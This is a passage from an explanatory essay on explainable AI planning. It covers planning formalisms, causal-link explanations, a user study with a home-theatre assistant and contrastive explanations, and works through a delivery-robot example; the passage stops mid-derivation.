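# What counts as an explanation in explainable AI planning, and why the field has no shared standard

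## Planning tasks, plans and the questions people ask about them

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, trace it to about 1966 and the need to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. The robot, Shakey, used STRIPS, a planner that the Stanford Research Institute developed in 1971, and a simplified form of its notation is still in common use. Sarwar (2026), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, lists warehouses, self-driving cars, air traffic control, search and rescue, and healthcare among the areas where planners are now used.

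Explainable AI planning (XAIP) studies how to explain the output of planning programs to people. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) argued that planning is a good place to attempt explainable AI because a planner works from an explicit description of the world, whereas nobody can fully say on what basis a neural network recognises a picture of a cat. They also admitted that they saw no clear way to define a good explanation. Researchers have since used "explanation" to mean different things: the role an action plays in a plan, a comparison with the plan the user expected, a correction of what the user believes, the cause of an outcome, or a conflict among goals.

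### States, actions, plans

The formal core is small. Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, define a planning task as a tuple $\langle F, A, I, G \rangle$. $F$ is a set of facts that can be true or false, $A$ is a set of actions, $I$ is the set of facts true at the start and $G$ is the set of facts that must be true at the end. A state is simply the set of facts that are true at a given moment. Each action $a$ has preconditions, which must hold before the action is possible, and effects, which are the facts it makes true, $\text{ADD}(a)$, and the facts it makes false, $\text{DEL}(a)$. It also has a cost. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the state

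$$(s \setminus \text{DEL}(a)) \cup \text{ADD}(a),$$

so whatever the action does not mention stays as it was. A plan is a sequence of actions, each possible in the state that the one before it leaves behind, whose final state contains every fact in $G$. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a plan is optimal if no other plan costs less.

Here is a task small enough to check by hand. A robot stands at a depot with a parcel that it must bring to a ward. It can go through the hall, or it can take a direct corridor with a locked fire door. Six actions describe the situation:

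| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | robot at depot, parcel at depot | robot holds parcel | parcel at depot | 1 |
| Depot to hall | robot at depot | robot in hall | robot at depot | 3 |
| Hall to ward | robot in hall | robot at ward | robot in hall | 3 |
| Unlock fire door | robot at depot | door unlocked | nothing | 5 |
| Take corridor | robot at depot, door unlocked | robot at ward | robot at depot | 2 |
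| Put down | robot at ward, robot holds parcel | parcel at ward | robot holds parcel | 1 |

At the start, the robot and the parcel are at the depot. The door is locked, which the task represents by leaving "door unlocked" out of the initial state. The goal is a single fact, "parcel at ward".

The hall plan is to pick up, go to the hall, go on to the ward and put down, which costs 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8. The corridor plan is to pick up, unlock, take the corridor and put down, which costs 1 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 9. The robot could also unlock before picking up, at the same cost. Unlocking the door and then going through the hall also delivers the parcel, so it is a plan too, but it costs 13. The hall plan is optimal because every plan must include picking up and putting down, which together cost 2, and getting to the ward costs at least 6 through the hall and at least 7 through the corridor.

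A planner is a program that searches for a plan. In the simplest method that Aiello and Georgievski describe, forward search, the program starts from the initial state, lists the actions whose preconditions hold, picks one, computes the next state and repeats until it reaches the goal or gets stuck. In the delivery task, three actions are possible at the start. One is going to the hall, but if the robot does this before picking up the parcel, it arrives at the ward with nothing to put down and no action that leads back, so the program has to try a different choice. Practical planners therefore use heuristics, which estimate how far a state is from the goal.

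People need explanations because planning tasks grow quickly. Aiello and Georgievski describe a freight company with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, where the action "load" alone has 45 million possible instances. Deciding whether a classical planning task has any plan at all is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. This is a worst-case result and may mean little for a particular application. Still, even a person who knows every truck and every road could not prove that the freight company's plan is optimal by looking at it, although such a proof took only one sentence for the delivery robot.

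Most researchers write such tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A committee chaired by Drew McDermott designed it for a 1998 planning competition so that different planners could run on the same problems. A PDDL description consists of a domain, which defines the kinds of facts and actions, and a problem, which gives one initial state and one goal. In the language's manual, *PDDL*, Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) use the example of someone who wants a briefcase and a dictionary at the office but wants the paycheck, which is inside the briefcase, to stay at home. They meant the language to express the "physics" of a domain and to contain no "advice" about which actions to try. A PDDL file for the delivery task therefore holds everything needed to show that the hall plan is optimal, but nothing about how any planner found it.

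### What there is to explain

Fox and colleagues listed six questions that a user might ask a planning system. Someone who asks such a question may want any of at least five different things explained.

People may ask about a single action, such as why the parcel must be picked up before leaving. The reason is that putting it down at the ward requires holding it. This is obvious here, but in long plans an action's purpose can be hard to see. Fox and colleagues mention a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. The purpose was to meet peak demand in the evening, when the network would be too heavily loaded to reconfigure.

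A plan can be poor even when each of its actions has a purpose. Every step of the corridor plan is needed for that plan to work. For example, unlocking the door makes the corridor passable, and the corridor leads to the ward. But the plan's total cost is 1 above the minimum. Showing what each step is for does not show that the plan is optimal, which may be what someone who asks "why this plan?" wants to know.

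Sometimes an explanation has to account for the absence of a plan. Suppose that cleaners close the hall and the key to the fire door is missing. The robot then cannot reach the ward, so the task is unsolvable. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) defines an unsolvable task as one in which no sequence of actions leads from the initial state to the goal. An explanation might identify the obstacles, or it might answer a question from *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020): what changes in the current state would make the problem solvable? But a planner may also fail to find a plan that exists. Fox and colleagues observe that planners are typically poor at proving that a task is unsolvable. In the hybrid systems Sarwar works on, which mix discrete steps with continuous quantities such as a battery's charge, no algorithm can decide in general whether a plan exists, so a planner's failure to find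 one does not prove that there is none.

People may also ask about the search, such as why the planner took ten minutes or why it tried the corridor first. The answers depend on the algorithm and its heuristic, but Fox and colleagues think terms like "heuristic distance to the goal" are the wrong vocabulary for explaining anything to a user. Many explanation methods deliberately leave out the search. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) presents a method that works with any planner and therefore, as the paper acknowledges, cannot directly address questions about the planning process.

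Finally, a plan can fail during execution. Classical planning assumes that the initial state is fully known, that each action has exactly one outcome and that nothing changes except through the actions. These assumptions don't hold in a hospital. If a bed blocks the hall when the robot gets there, the hall plan was still optimal for the task as described, and the explanation must cover how the building differed from the description. Fox and colleagues describe an underwater inspection mission in which the vehicle detected, at time 215 in the plan, that two waypoints were not connected, although its plan relied on travelling between them at time 401. The explanation for replanning consisted of the changed fact and the later action that depended on it. An observer might also want to know why a visible surprise, such as a slow current, did not call for a new plan.

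### Who asks, and what they had in mind instead

*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of explainee, the person who receives the explanation. The end user works with the system or is affected by its plans, like a nurse waiting on the ward. The domain designer wrote the task description; in the example this is the technician who decided that unlocking costs 5. The algorithm designer builds the planner, and may share no expertise with the domain designer. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* points out that the division could be finer. Even these three categories matter, because a technician who asks why the robot went through the hall may be worried that the 5 is a typing error, while the nurse has probably never seen that number.

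*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) describes earlier techniques for explaining plans as closer to debugging aids for experts than to the explanations people give one another every day. Miller (2017) made the same complaint about explainable AI as a whole in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that most of the work relied on researchers' own intuitions about what a good explanation is, and that the people who understand a system best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user.

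Miller's survey of philosophy and psychology also popularized two terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The fact is the event that happened, and the foil is the event the questioner had in mind instead, whether stated or not. In the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?", the foil may be that she leaves it closed, that she opens the window, or that Michael opens the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well.

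The delivery robot's route has similar foils. "Why did you go through the hall?" may mean "rather than down the corridor", "rather than waiting for someone to open the fire door", or "rather than leaving the job to the other robot". Comparing 8 with 9 answers only the first of these. Foils can also be partial. Chakraborti and colleagues treat "why is this action not in the plan?" as a question whose foil is the set of all plans that contain the action. For "why didn't you unlock the door?", that set includes the corridor plans at 9 and the pointless detour at 13, and a full answer has to show that none of them beats 8.

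Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, follow the psychologist Denis Hilton in holding that every why-question has a foil. If someone asks why a car took road A, they supply the foil "instead of a different route", imagine that other route, find that it takes longer, and conclude that the car took road A to save time. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber disagree. They think that some questions are plain requests for the facts, usually out of curiosity, and call for an unbroken causal story. Miller also cites Lipton's warning that one can always invent a foil by reading "why P?" as "why P rather than not P?", but answering that question means giving all the causes of P, which removes the advantage of having a foil. The experienced nurse who always uses the corridor certainly has a rival route in mind when she asks about the robot's,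 but a nurse new to the ward who wonders how the robot gets around may not.

### An explanation as a product and as an exchange

"Explanation" can also mean two different things: a product, which is a set of facts that accounts for something (the locked door, the cost of unlocking it, the sum), or an exchange in which one person gets another to understand. Miller separates the product from two processes, the mental work of finding and selecting causes and the social work of conveying them. He insists that extracting and displaying a chain of causes does not yet explain anything to anyone. Merhout and Inclezan draw on the same tradition when they apply the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation to explanations. The explainer should be truthful, give as much information as the listener needs and no more, keep to the point, and be clear.

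The choice between these senses affects what counts as success. If an explanation is a product, a researcher working alone can check whether its facts are true, whether they imply that the plan is optimal, and whether a smaller set would be enough. An exchange can't be checked this way. In the account by Chakraborti and colleagues, the questions and answers continue until the explainee is satisfied, and the facts that satisfy one person may baffle another. Satisfaction is also a risky target. Miller notes that if the aim is to win someone's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation could work better than the true one.

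All this makes "why did you go through the hall?" a harder question than it looks. Each of the following answers is correct:

- The hall leads to the ward, and the parcel has to be at the ward.
- The hall plan costs 8 and the corridor plan costs 9.
- The fire door is locked.
- Unlocking the door costs 5. Had it cost less than 4, the corridor would have been the cheaper way.
- The planner searches until no cheaper plan can exist, and this is the plan it returned. (This one assumes a planner that guarantees optimal plans.)

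The five answers differ in kind. The first gives the action's role in the plan, and the second compares the plan with an alternative. The third supplies a fact about the building that the questioner may have had wrong. The fourth describes a change to the task that would have led to another course of action, which is the sort of answer *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) proposes. The fifth is about the program. Miller finds a similar range when he applies Aristotle's four types of cause to a planner for a search-and-rescue robot. One can explain its behaviour by the hardware, the model it received, the algorithm or the goal.

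The definitions of a task and a plan are enough to check that the first four answers are true, but not to choose among them. A nurse who believes the fire door is open will calculate 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 for the corridor, and if the answer is "8 against 9" she will think the robot cannot add. The technician already knows the door is locked and learns nothing from being told so.

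## Explaining plans before 2017: causal links, hypotheses and narration

The oldest kind of explanation in planning gives an action's role in the plan, for example in answer to "why did you go through the hall?" Planning programs first recorded this information for their own use. STRIPS stored a "triangle table" with each plan, which recorded how the plan's actions depended on the state of the world. Kambhampati and Hendler (1992), in *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*, recall a film in which Charley Rosen, the founder of Shakey's laboratory, disturbs the boxes that the robot Shakey is moving. The program that monitored the robot used the triangle table to recover and finish the plan.

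### The links that hold a plan together

A causal link is a relation inside a plan: one action makes true a condition that a later action, or the goal, needs. Kambhampati (1990), in *A Theory of Plan Modification*, gave the idea a precise form and called each link a validation. A validation is a 4-tuple

$$\langle E, n_s, C, n_d \rangle,$$

where the effect $E$ of the step $n_s$ satisfies the condition $C$ of the step $n_d$, and $n_s$ comes before $n_d$. The initial state counts as a step whose effects are the facts true at the start, and the goal counts as a step whose conditions are the facts required at the end. The hall plan has seven links:

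| Source | Condition | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Start | parcel at depot | Pick up |
| Start | robot at depot | Pick up |
| Start | robot at depot | Depot to hall |
| Depot to hall | robot in hall | Hall to ward |
| Hall to ward | robot at ward | Put down |
| Pick up | robot holds parcel | Put down |
| Put down | parcel at ward | Goal |

Kambhampati called the whole set of links the plan's validation structure and regarded it as an explanation of why the plan is correct. Kambhampati and Hendler define a correct plan by three requirements. Every precondition and every goal must have a link that supports it. No step that could fall between a link's source and its destination may undo the condition the link supports. Every link must also lead, through a chain of further links, to a goal.

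The hall plan satisfies every rule. If the robot went to the hall before picking up the parcel, the move would make "robot at depot" false and break the link that supplies that fact to the pick-up. The plan that unlocks the fire door but still goes through the hall, at a cost of 13, breaks the last rule. The unlocking step is useless because no later action uses the unlocked door, so the chain of links stops there.

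Kambhampati's program PRIAR used this explanation to adapt old plans to new tasks. It identified which links the differences between the tasks would break, then removed steps that no longer had a purpose, added tasks for conditions that had lost their support, and sent the result to the planner to complete. On block-stacking problems, this was 1.5 to 50 times faster than planning from scratch. In a companion paper, *Mapping and Retrieval During Plan Reuse* (1990), Kambhampati used the amount of disturbance to the links to rank old plans by how much work they would take to adapt.

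Suppose the technician leaves the fire door unlocked. If PRIAR starts from the old corridor plan, it prunes the unlocking step because the initial state already supplies "door unlocked", which leaves a plan that costs 4. If it starts from the old hall plan, it changes nothing, because the door appears in none of the seven links and all of them still hold. The robot therefore keeps using a plan that costs 8 when one that costs 4 is available. Kambhampati acknowledged that the structure represents none of the considerations that make a plan optimal. It also explains correctness only with respect to the planner's own description of the domain, so the links won't reveal errors in that description.

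### "Why is this step here?" as a proof

Two decades later, Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012) used the same links in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users* to answer people's questions about a plan. They had in mind users who carry out the plan themselves and may well doubt it, such as fire brigades on a mission or elderly people who get help with daily activities. Their planner combined causal links with task decomposition. It can start with an abstract task such as "send the picture" and replace it with a predefined set of smaller tasks, called a method, and it keeps replacing tasks this way until only directly executable actions remain.

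Their explanations are proofs in first-order logic. $\text{CR}(s, p, s')$ means that step $s$ supplies the condition $p$ to step $s'$, and $\text{DR}(s, m, s')$ means that $s$ entered the plan when the planner decomposed the abstract step $s'$ by the method $m$. $\text{Nec}(s)$ means that $s$ is necessary for the plan to be a solution. Four rules produce such conclusions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{CR}(s, g, \text{goal}) &\Rightarrow \text{Nec}(s)\\
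\text{CR}(s, p, s') \wedge \text{Nec}(s') &\Rightarrow \text{Nec}(s)\\
\text{DR}(s, m_{\text{top}}, \text{top}) &\Rightarrow \text{Nec}(s)\\
\text{DR}(s, m, s') \wedge \text{Nec}(s') &\Rightarrow \text{Nec}(s)
\end{aligned}
$$

In words, a step is necessary if it achieves a goal, if it supplies something to a necessary step, if the task description asked for it outright (which is what "top" encodes), or if it is part of a necessary abstract step. To explain a step is to prove that it is necessary. For "why go to the hall?" the proof takes three applications of the rules:

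1. Putting the parcel down makes "parcel at ward" true, which is the goal. So putting down is necessary.
2. Going from the hall to the ward makes "robot at ward" true, which putting down needs. So that move is necessary.
3. Going from the depot to the hall makes "robot in hall" true, which the move to the ward needs. So going to the hall is necessary.

Suppose the technician had also written an abstract task, "reach the ward", with one method through the hall and another through the corridor, and had put it in the task description. The answer could then be shorter: the robot goes to the hall as part of reaching the ward, which the technician asked for. Seegebarth and colleagues warn that explanations built from decomposition alone may be too short to inform anyone, so they added rules by which an abstract task inherits the links of the steps inside it. This lets one proof move between levels.

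They also handled questions about order. No link runs from picking up the parcel to going to the hall, but the pick-up has to come first because leaving the depot would destroy a condition the pick-up depends on. A planner of this type records that it ordered two steps to avoid such a threat, and the proof can cite that record.

A correct proof can still make a strange explanation. In Seegebarth and colleagues' main example, a phone assistant plans to open the photo album, select a picture and send it by e-mail. The goal contains two facts, that the e-mail has been sent and that the picture is attached. The rules therefore allow the explanation that the user has to send the picture because it should be attached to an e-mail. They call this explanation sound but unreasonable. To fix it, they added an abstract fact, "picture transferred", which an e-mail, a fax or a multimedia message can each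 bring about. The assistant can then give the transfer as the reason.

There were also far too many proofs. The researchers took a plan with 26 executable steps and 21 abstract ones and gave their prototype two seconds per step to find as many explanations as possible. It found between 1 and 8,147 per step, with an average of 961, and found every explanation for 37 of the 47 steps. In the hall plan, every action has exactly one explanation by causal links, because each supplies exactly one condition that anything else uses. When steps supply several such conditions, the chains branch, and the number of chains can grow exponentially with the distance to the goal.

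So finding an explanation was easy, but Seegebarth and colleagues left the harder problem of choosing one to future user studies. They suggested that the choice might depend on the explanation's length, whether the user knows the tasks it mentions, how critical those tasks are, and the level of abstraction. They also considered leaving out links that a user might find confusing. They note that this would technically destroy the correctness of the proof, but that someone who knows the domain may be able to fill the gap.

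### A trial with home-theatre cables

In 2014, a group including Susanne Biundo and Bernd Schattenberg, two of the four researchers behind these proofs, built the method into an assistant that helps people set up a home theatre. Bercher, Biundo and colleagues describe the assistant in *Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain*. It plans which cable goes into which port, gives the instructions one at a time, and answers users who ask why a step is there. Each rule has a text template, and the assistant can translate a proof into sentences line by line.

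The assistant also used causal links to determine whether an unexpected event affects the plan. A link is active if its source has already happened and its destination has not. When the delivery robot is in the hall, the two active links are "robot in hall", which the next move needs, and "robot holds parcel", which putting the parcel down needs. Unlocking the fire door at that moment would not matter, but taking the parcel from the robot would make the plan fail immediately, even though the action that needs the parcel comes last. This covers the questions that Fox and colleagues later listed about why a system does or does not have to replan.

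To test the explanations, Bercher and colleagues asked 59 people to connect a satellite receiver, a Blu-ray player, an amplifier and a television. Everyone received written and spoken instructions with photographs of the right ports. The researchers had turned the prototype into a fixed slide show that only seemed interactive, so that everyone had the same experience. They randomly assigned 29 people to a control group and 30 to a group that also saw two explanations at set points, whether they wanted them or not. The longer explanation gave the purpose of a step, which was to get the video signal from the player to the television, and listed the adapter and cables the signal passes through. Afterwards, everyone rated how certain they were that the setup met the requirements on a five-level scale.

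The researchers expected the explanations to raise this certainty, but it averaged 4.50 with explanations and 4.66 without. Ratings of the assistant as a whole were also slightly lower with explanations, at 25.8 against 27.4 out of 30. Neither difference was statistically significant. People who doubted that they could have managed with the manuals alone liked the assistant significantly better, but both groups had the assistant, so the trial could not measure what it added.

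Bercher and colleagues offered several reasons. A mistake mattered little, since anyone could switch the devices on and see whether they worked, so being asked to reason about correctness may have been annoying. Some participants may have suspected that the experimenters were trying to fool them. Judging by the comments, people objected more to the explanations being compulsory than to their content. Four of the five comments on the explanations' quality were positive. The paper still concludes that the ability to explain appears to be an important and beneficial feature of assistants, a stronger claim than its numbers support.

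The result is weak evidence against causal-link explanations too. The control group's score of 4.66 out of 5 left hardly any room for improvement, and nobody in the trial had asked why. The measure was also doubtful. Some participants were "certain" of their setup although they had forgotten to connect some cables, and a good explanation should have made them less confident.

### Telling what happened, and guessing what happened

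The longer home-theatre explanation mostly describes the route the signal takes. In *Verbalization* (2016), by Stephanie Rosenthal, Sai Selvaraj and Manuela Veloso, a mobile robot describes its own journeys in ordinary language. According to Chakraborti and colleagues, these descriptions can vary in abstraction, specificity and locality. For the delivery robot, abstraction would determine whether it uses map coordinates or words like "hall" and "ward". Specificity would determine whether it reports every leg of the trip or summarises the trip in one sentence, and locality whether it covers the whole trip or only the part near the fire door.

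The nurse and the technician could thus get different but true accounts of the same trip. Rosenthal and her colleagues let the level of detail be set for each listener, whereas Seegebarth's group had only listed it among the things that might matter. But "I picked up the parcel, went through the hall and put it down at the ward" describes what the robot did without explaining why it did it.

Narration starts from a known route, but people also want explanations for what they find when nobody knows what happened. Suppose a nurse comes in one morning and sees the parcel at the ward and the fire door unlocked. *Preferred Explanations* (Sohrabi, Baier and McIlraith, 2011) defines an explanation of such observations as a course of events that would have produced them, and shows that a planner can find one. In the simplest case, the observations take the place of the goal. The explanation is then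 the plan itself, a sequence of actions that starts from what the nurse knows about the previous evening and ends with the parcel at the ward and the door unlocked.

The hall plan can't explain the observations because it leaves the door locked, even though it is optimal for the delivery. Two explanations remain if we ignore the order of the first two steps. Either the robot unlocked the door and took the corridor, or it unlocked the door and went through the hall anyway. Both account for everything the nurse saw. Most people would believe the first, because whoever unlocks a door usually means to go through it, but the observations don't contain that knowledge about robots and doors. Sohrabi and colleagues express such knowledge as preferences over explanations. They write these preferences in a past-time temporal logic, so that a preference can refer to what happened before the robot reached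 the ward.

In 2011 work on a related problem, Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk explained a mismatch between the expected and the observed state with a partly ordered set of actions, observations and unobservable outside events, according to Seegebarth and colleagues. In both cases an explanation is a hypothesis that can be false, unlike a causal-link proof, which is true of its plan by construction. It is also a more modest claim than one about actual causation, which identifies the event in a history that brought about the outcome. Planning researchers took up actual causation later.

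### Used, but was it needed?

The main objection to causal links is that they show that an action is used, not that it was needed or better than another. Every step of the corridor plan has a purpose although the plan is not optimal, and the formal proofs inherit the problem. "Why unlock the fire door?" has a proof as good as the one for going to the hall:

1. Putting the parcel down achieves the goal, so it is necessary.
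2. Taking the corridor puts the robot at the ward, which putting down needs, so taking the corridor is necessary.
3. Unlocking the fire door makes "door unlocked" true, which taking the corridor needs, so unlocking is necessary.

This proof has the same number of steps and uses the same rules, and neither the steps nor the rules include costs. A nurse could use causal links to find the pointless unlocking in the plan that costs 13, but not to learn that the robot should have gone through the hall.

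Seegebarth and colleagues concede most of this. They explain that a step is "necessary" only in the sense that removing it would make the plan unexecutable, and that another solution may not contain it. They distinguish such steps from action landmarks, which are actions that every solution contains. In the delivery task, picking up and putting down are landmarks, while going to the hall and unlocking the door are not.

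Even their narrower reading is too generous in one case. Suppose the door in the corridor plan is unlocked from the start. A plan that still includes the unlocking, with a link from it to the corridor, meets every condition in their definition of a solution, and the three-step proof still holds. Yet the robot could skip the unlocking and the rest of the plan would work, at a cost of 4. The link records where the planner took the condition from, but the condition may have had another source.

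The home-theatre text has the same gap. It told people where the signal went but not why the assistant chose an HDMI-to-DVI adapter over a plain cable, which a user may well want to know.

One defence of causal links is that they are a good way to make sense of a plan, which Fox and colleagues separate from explaining why the planner decided as it did. They place the work of Seegebarth's group in the first category. In a long plan, like the one for the electricity network, a chain of links may be what the user is missing. But when the plan is as short as the delivery robot's, the questioner is more likely to have an alternative action in mind, and "because it got me closer to the goal" only states the obvious.

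Another reply is that a system need not recite every link. In 2019, Chakraborti and several co-workers at IBM developed a way to minimise the number of links, for a smart meeting room. According to a survey by Chakraborti and colleagues, the method is designed for a listener who knows nothing about the task, and it computes the smallest set of causal links that justifies every action in the plan. This deals with the thousands of proofs. In the hall plan, four of the seven links are enough to give each action a purpose, because the three from the initial state show only what made an action possible. The corridor plan has eight links, four of them from the initial state, so it can also be reduced to four. The two justifications are therefore equally short, and they still leave out the difference between 8 and 9.

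Some work from before 2012 did compare actions, though in a different setting. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, dealt with tasks in which an action can have several outcomes, each with a known probability, and in which some states are worth more than others. A solution to such a task is a policy, which prescribes an action for every state. They justify an action by how often it can be expected to lead to valuable states. This works because, in the simplest form, the value of a policy is a sum over states,

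$$V = \sum_s f(s)\, r(s),$$

where $f(s)$ is how often the policy can be expected to reach the state $s$ and $r(s)$ is what $s$ is worth.

Suppose getting the parcel to the ward on time is worth 10 and having enough battery left for the next job is worth 2. Through the hall, the robot is on time in 90% of cases and has enough battery in 50%, which gives 9 + 1 = 10. Through the corridor, it is on time in only 60% of cases because the lock on the fire door sometimes sticks, but it always has enough battery, which gives 6 + 2 = 8. A full justification of the hall would mention both punctuality and battery. Punctuality is enough, though, because the hall would still score 9 against the corridor's 8 if it never left the robot enough battery. The statement about punctuality is therefore a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of statements that completely justifies the choice.

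In a talk on the work, Poupart described the statements as template sentences that the system fills in with the relevant information. The templates do not depend on the domain and require no extra work from the person who models the task. Khan and colleagues applied them to advising undergraduates on courses and to helping people with dementia wash their hands, and they evaluated the course advice in a study with students. In the delivery robot example, the nurse would learn from such a template that the parcel arrives on time more often through the hall than through the corridor, but not that the lock sticks.

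## Contrastive explanation from 2017: why this plan rather than that one

Causal links give each action a purpose but compare it with nothing. The 2017 roadmap by Fox and colleagues put the comparison first. They regard a request for an explanation as an attempt to get at some knowledge that the questioner lacks and believes the system has. By that measure "because it got me closer to the goal" explains nothing, since anyone who asks about a plan already assumes that its actions serve the goal. The six questions on their list differ in which knowledge is missing:

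| Question | In the delivery task | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | Why go to the hall? | In a long plan, the later action that this one makes possible; in a short plan, a comparison with what the user would have done |
| Why didn't you do something else? | Why not take the corridor? | A flaw in the plan that uses the other action, or evidence that it is no better |
| Why is your way cheaper, safer or more efficient than mine? | Why is the hall cheaper? | Both plans measured on the scale the user named |
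| Why can't you do that? | Why can't you deliver while the hall is closed and the key is missing? | A proof that no plan exists, short enough to follow |
| Why do you need to replan now? | Why did you stop in the hall? | The fact that changed and the later action that depends on it |
| Why don't you need to replan? | Someone has unlocked the fire door, so why carry on? | Evidence that the plan does not depend on the surprise |

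The measure in the third question may not be the one the planner used. For complex tasks with durations and numeric quantities, several planners in 2017 could minimise a plan's duration, but almost none could minimise anything else, such as total cost. Fox and colleagues therefore propose running both plans through VAL, a program that checks plans and can score them by a chosen measure. If the nurse asks why the hall is quieter, the correct answer may be that the hall is not quieter and that the planner was minimising cost.

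For the second question, they propose to carry out the plan up to the point where the user disagrees, insert the user's action, and let the planner continue from the resulting state. Suppose the nurse objects after the pick-up and wants the robot to unlock the fire door. The robot is then at the depot with the parcel, and the door is unlocked. The continuation with the lowest total is to take the corridor and put the parcel down, which brings the whole plan to 9, compared with 8 for the original.

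However, the planner may undo the user's action. If the robot has to drive up to the fire door before unlocking it, at a cost of 0.2 each way, the nurse might insert only this drive. Turning round and using the hall then costs 8.4 in total, while carrying on through the door costs 9.2, so even an optimal planner will turn round. The nurse gets back the original plan plus a pointless detour. Fox and colleagues consider forbidding the planner to return to the state where the user intervened, but it may still rejoin the original plan a few steps later. In that case, they suggest that the explanation can give the cost of each route up to the point where the two meet, and that the user can insert further actions.

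### Why contrast became central

Miller's survey of philosophy and psychology, whose journal version appeared in 2019, gave planning researchers broader grounds for such comparisons. According to Sarwar, they took three properties of explanations from it: explanations are social, selective and contrastive. The third became especially popular among planning researchers.

Contrastive answers are attractive partly because they are short. Lipton argued that a complete causal explanation is too demanding for people, whereas answering a contrastive question requires only the difference between two cases. A full explanation of the hall plan would cover all seven of its causal links. Comparing it with the corridor plan leaves only 3 + 3 for the hall and 5 + 2 for the corridor, because picking up and putting down are the same in both.

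A stated foil also shows which question the user means, as in the example of Elizabeth and the door. A planner can work out the alternative in full, action by action, whereas someone explaining a historical event has to imagine how things would have gone otherwise. Miller's sources did not have this advantage of planning in mind. Miller later defined contrastive explanation in terms of structural causal models, which start from causes rather than from alternative plans.

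### What people ask when they watch a plan

Six researchers, including Long and Magazzeni from the 2017 roadmap, turned the proposal into a working method in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*. Before building it, they asked fifteen people with no background in planning to watch three animated plans and write down their questions, along with the moment in the video that prompted each one. The plans showed a robot arranging objects on a grid, a family crossing a river by boat, and trucks and aeroplanes delivering six packages.

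They produced 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why", six with "what" and five with "how". Krarup and colleagues classified 151 of them, or 89.9%, as contrastive questions about decisions in the plan, and sorted these into seven types:

| Type of question | Number |
|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan, rather than left out? | 75 |
| Why this action at this point, rather than that one? | 35 |
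| Why is this action not in the plan? | 17 |
| Why is this action before that one, rather than after it (or the reverse)? | 10 |
| Why does this action happen outside a certain period, rather than only within it? | 6 |
| Why does this action happen now, rather than earlier or later? | 6 |
| Why does this action not happen within a certain period? | 2 |
| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 |

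The instructions favoured this result to some extent. For the second and third videos, the researchers told participants to ask only about actions or decisions in the plan. They set no such limit for the first video, where 65 of the 67 questions were still why-questions. But participants had to note the moment that prompted each question, which probably drew their attention to single events in that video too.

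When a participant named no alternative, the researchers supplied one, usually that the action should not have happened. Lipton warned about this move, and the most common type of question, which made up almost half of the 151, depends heavily on it. Only 35 questions named another action, as when one participant asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman and added that the fisherman should have picked up the daughter. The study is therefore clear evidence that people ask why particular actions happen, but weaker evidence that they usually have a definite alternative in mind.

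The share also depends on how well people know the task. Krarup and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Penney and co-workers in which people assessed a program playing the strategy game StarCraft. More than 70% of their questions began with "what", apparently because the game hides so much information. When engineers automated drilling with a planner, early users mainly asked about the model and only asked about single actions once they trusted it. So the technician who has just written the delivery task may ask different questions from a nurse who has watched the robot for a month.

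### From a question to a new planning task

The central idea is to turn the foil into a constraint and plan again. Let $\Pi$ be a planning task and $\varphi$ a condition that every plan either meets or fails, such as "the robot takes the corridor". Krarup and colleagues define the restricted task $\Pi \times \varphi$ as one whose plans are all plans for $\Pi$ that meet $\varphi$. They call this task a hypothetical model and its solution a hypothetical plan.

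To get an explanation, the user first asks a question. The system derives the constraint $\varphi$ from it and builds the task $\Pi \times \varphi$, the planner solves that task, and the system shows the new plan beside the old one. The planner needs no changes because the system writes the constraint into the task description. Researchers call this translation a compilation.

The compilation for "why is action $a$ not in the plan?" has to force $a$ into the plan. The published version handles actions with durations, but the idea carries over to the simpler tasks $\langle F, A, I, G \rangle$ used so far. The system invents a new fact, $\text{done}_a$, and replaces $a$ with a copy $a'$ that has the same preconditions, cost and effects, except that it also makes the new fact true:

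$$
\begin{aligned}
F' &= F \cup \{\text{done}_a\}\\
A' &= (A \setminus \{a\}) \cup \{a'\}, \quad \text{ADD}(a') = \text{ADD}(a) \cup \{\text{done}_a\}\\
I' &= I\\
G' &= G \cup \{\text{done}_a\}
\end{aligned}
$$

The new fact is false at the start, the goal requires it, and only $a'$ can make it true. Every plan for the new task must therefore contain $a'$. No action has $\text{done}_a$ as a precondition, so replacing $a'$ with $a$ in any plan for the new task gives a plan for the original task.

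When the nurse asks "why didn't you take the corridor?", the system makes "corridor taken" an effect of taking the corridor and adds it to the goal, alongside "parcel at ward". The hall plan no longer solves the task because it leaves "corridor taken" false. Any plan that solves the new task must take the corridor (cost 2), which requires unlocking the door (5), and must pick up the parcel (1) and put it down (1). The lowest-cost hypothetical plan is therefore the corridor plan, and the cost rises from 8 to 9.

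With an optimal planner, this difference has an exact meaning. Write $c^*$ for the lowest cost of any plan for a task. The plans for $\Pi \times \varphi$ are all plans for $\Pi$, so

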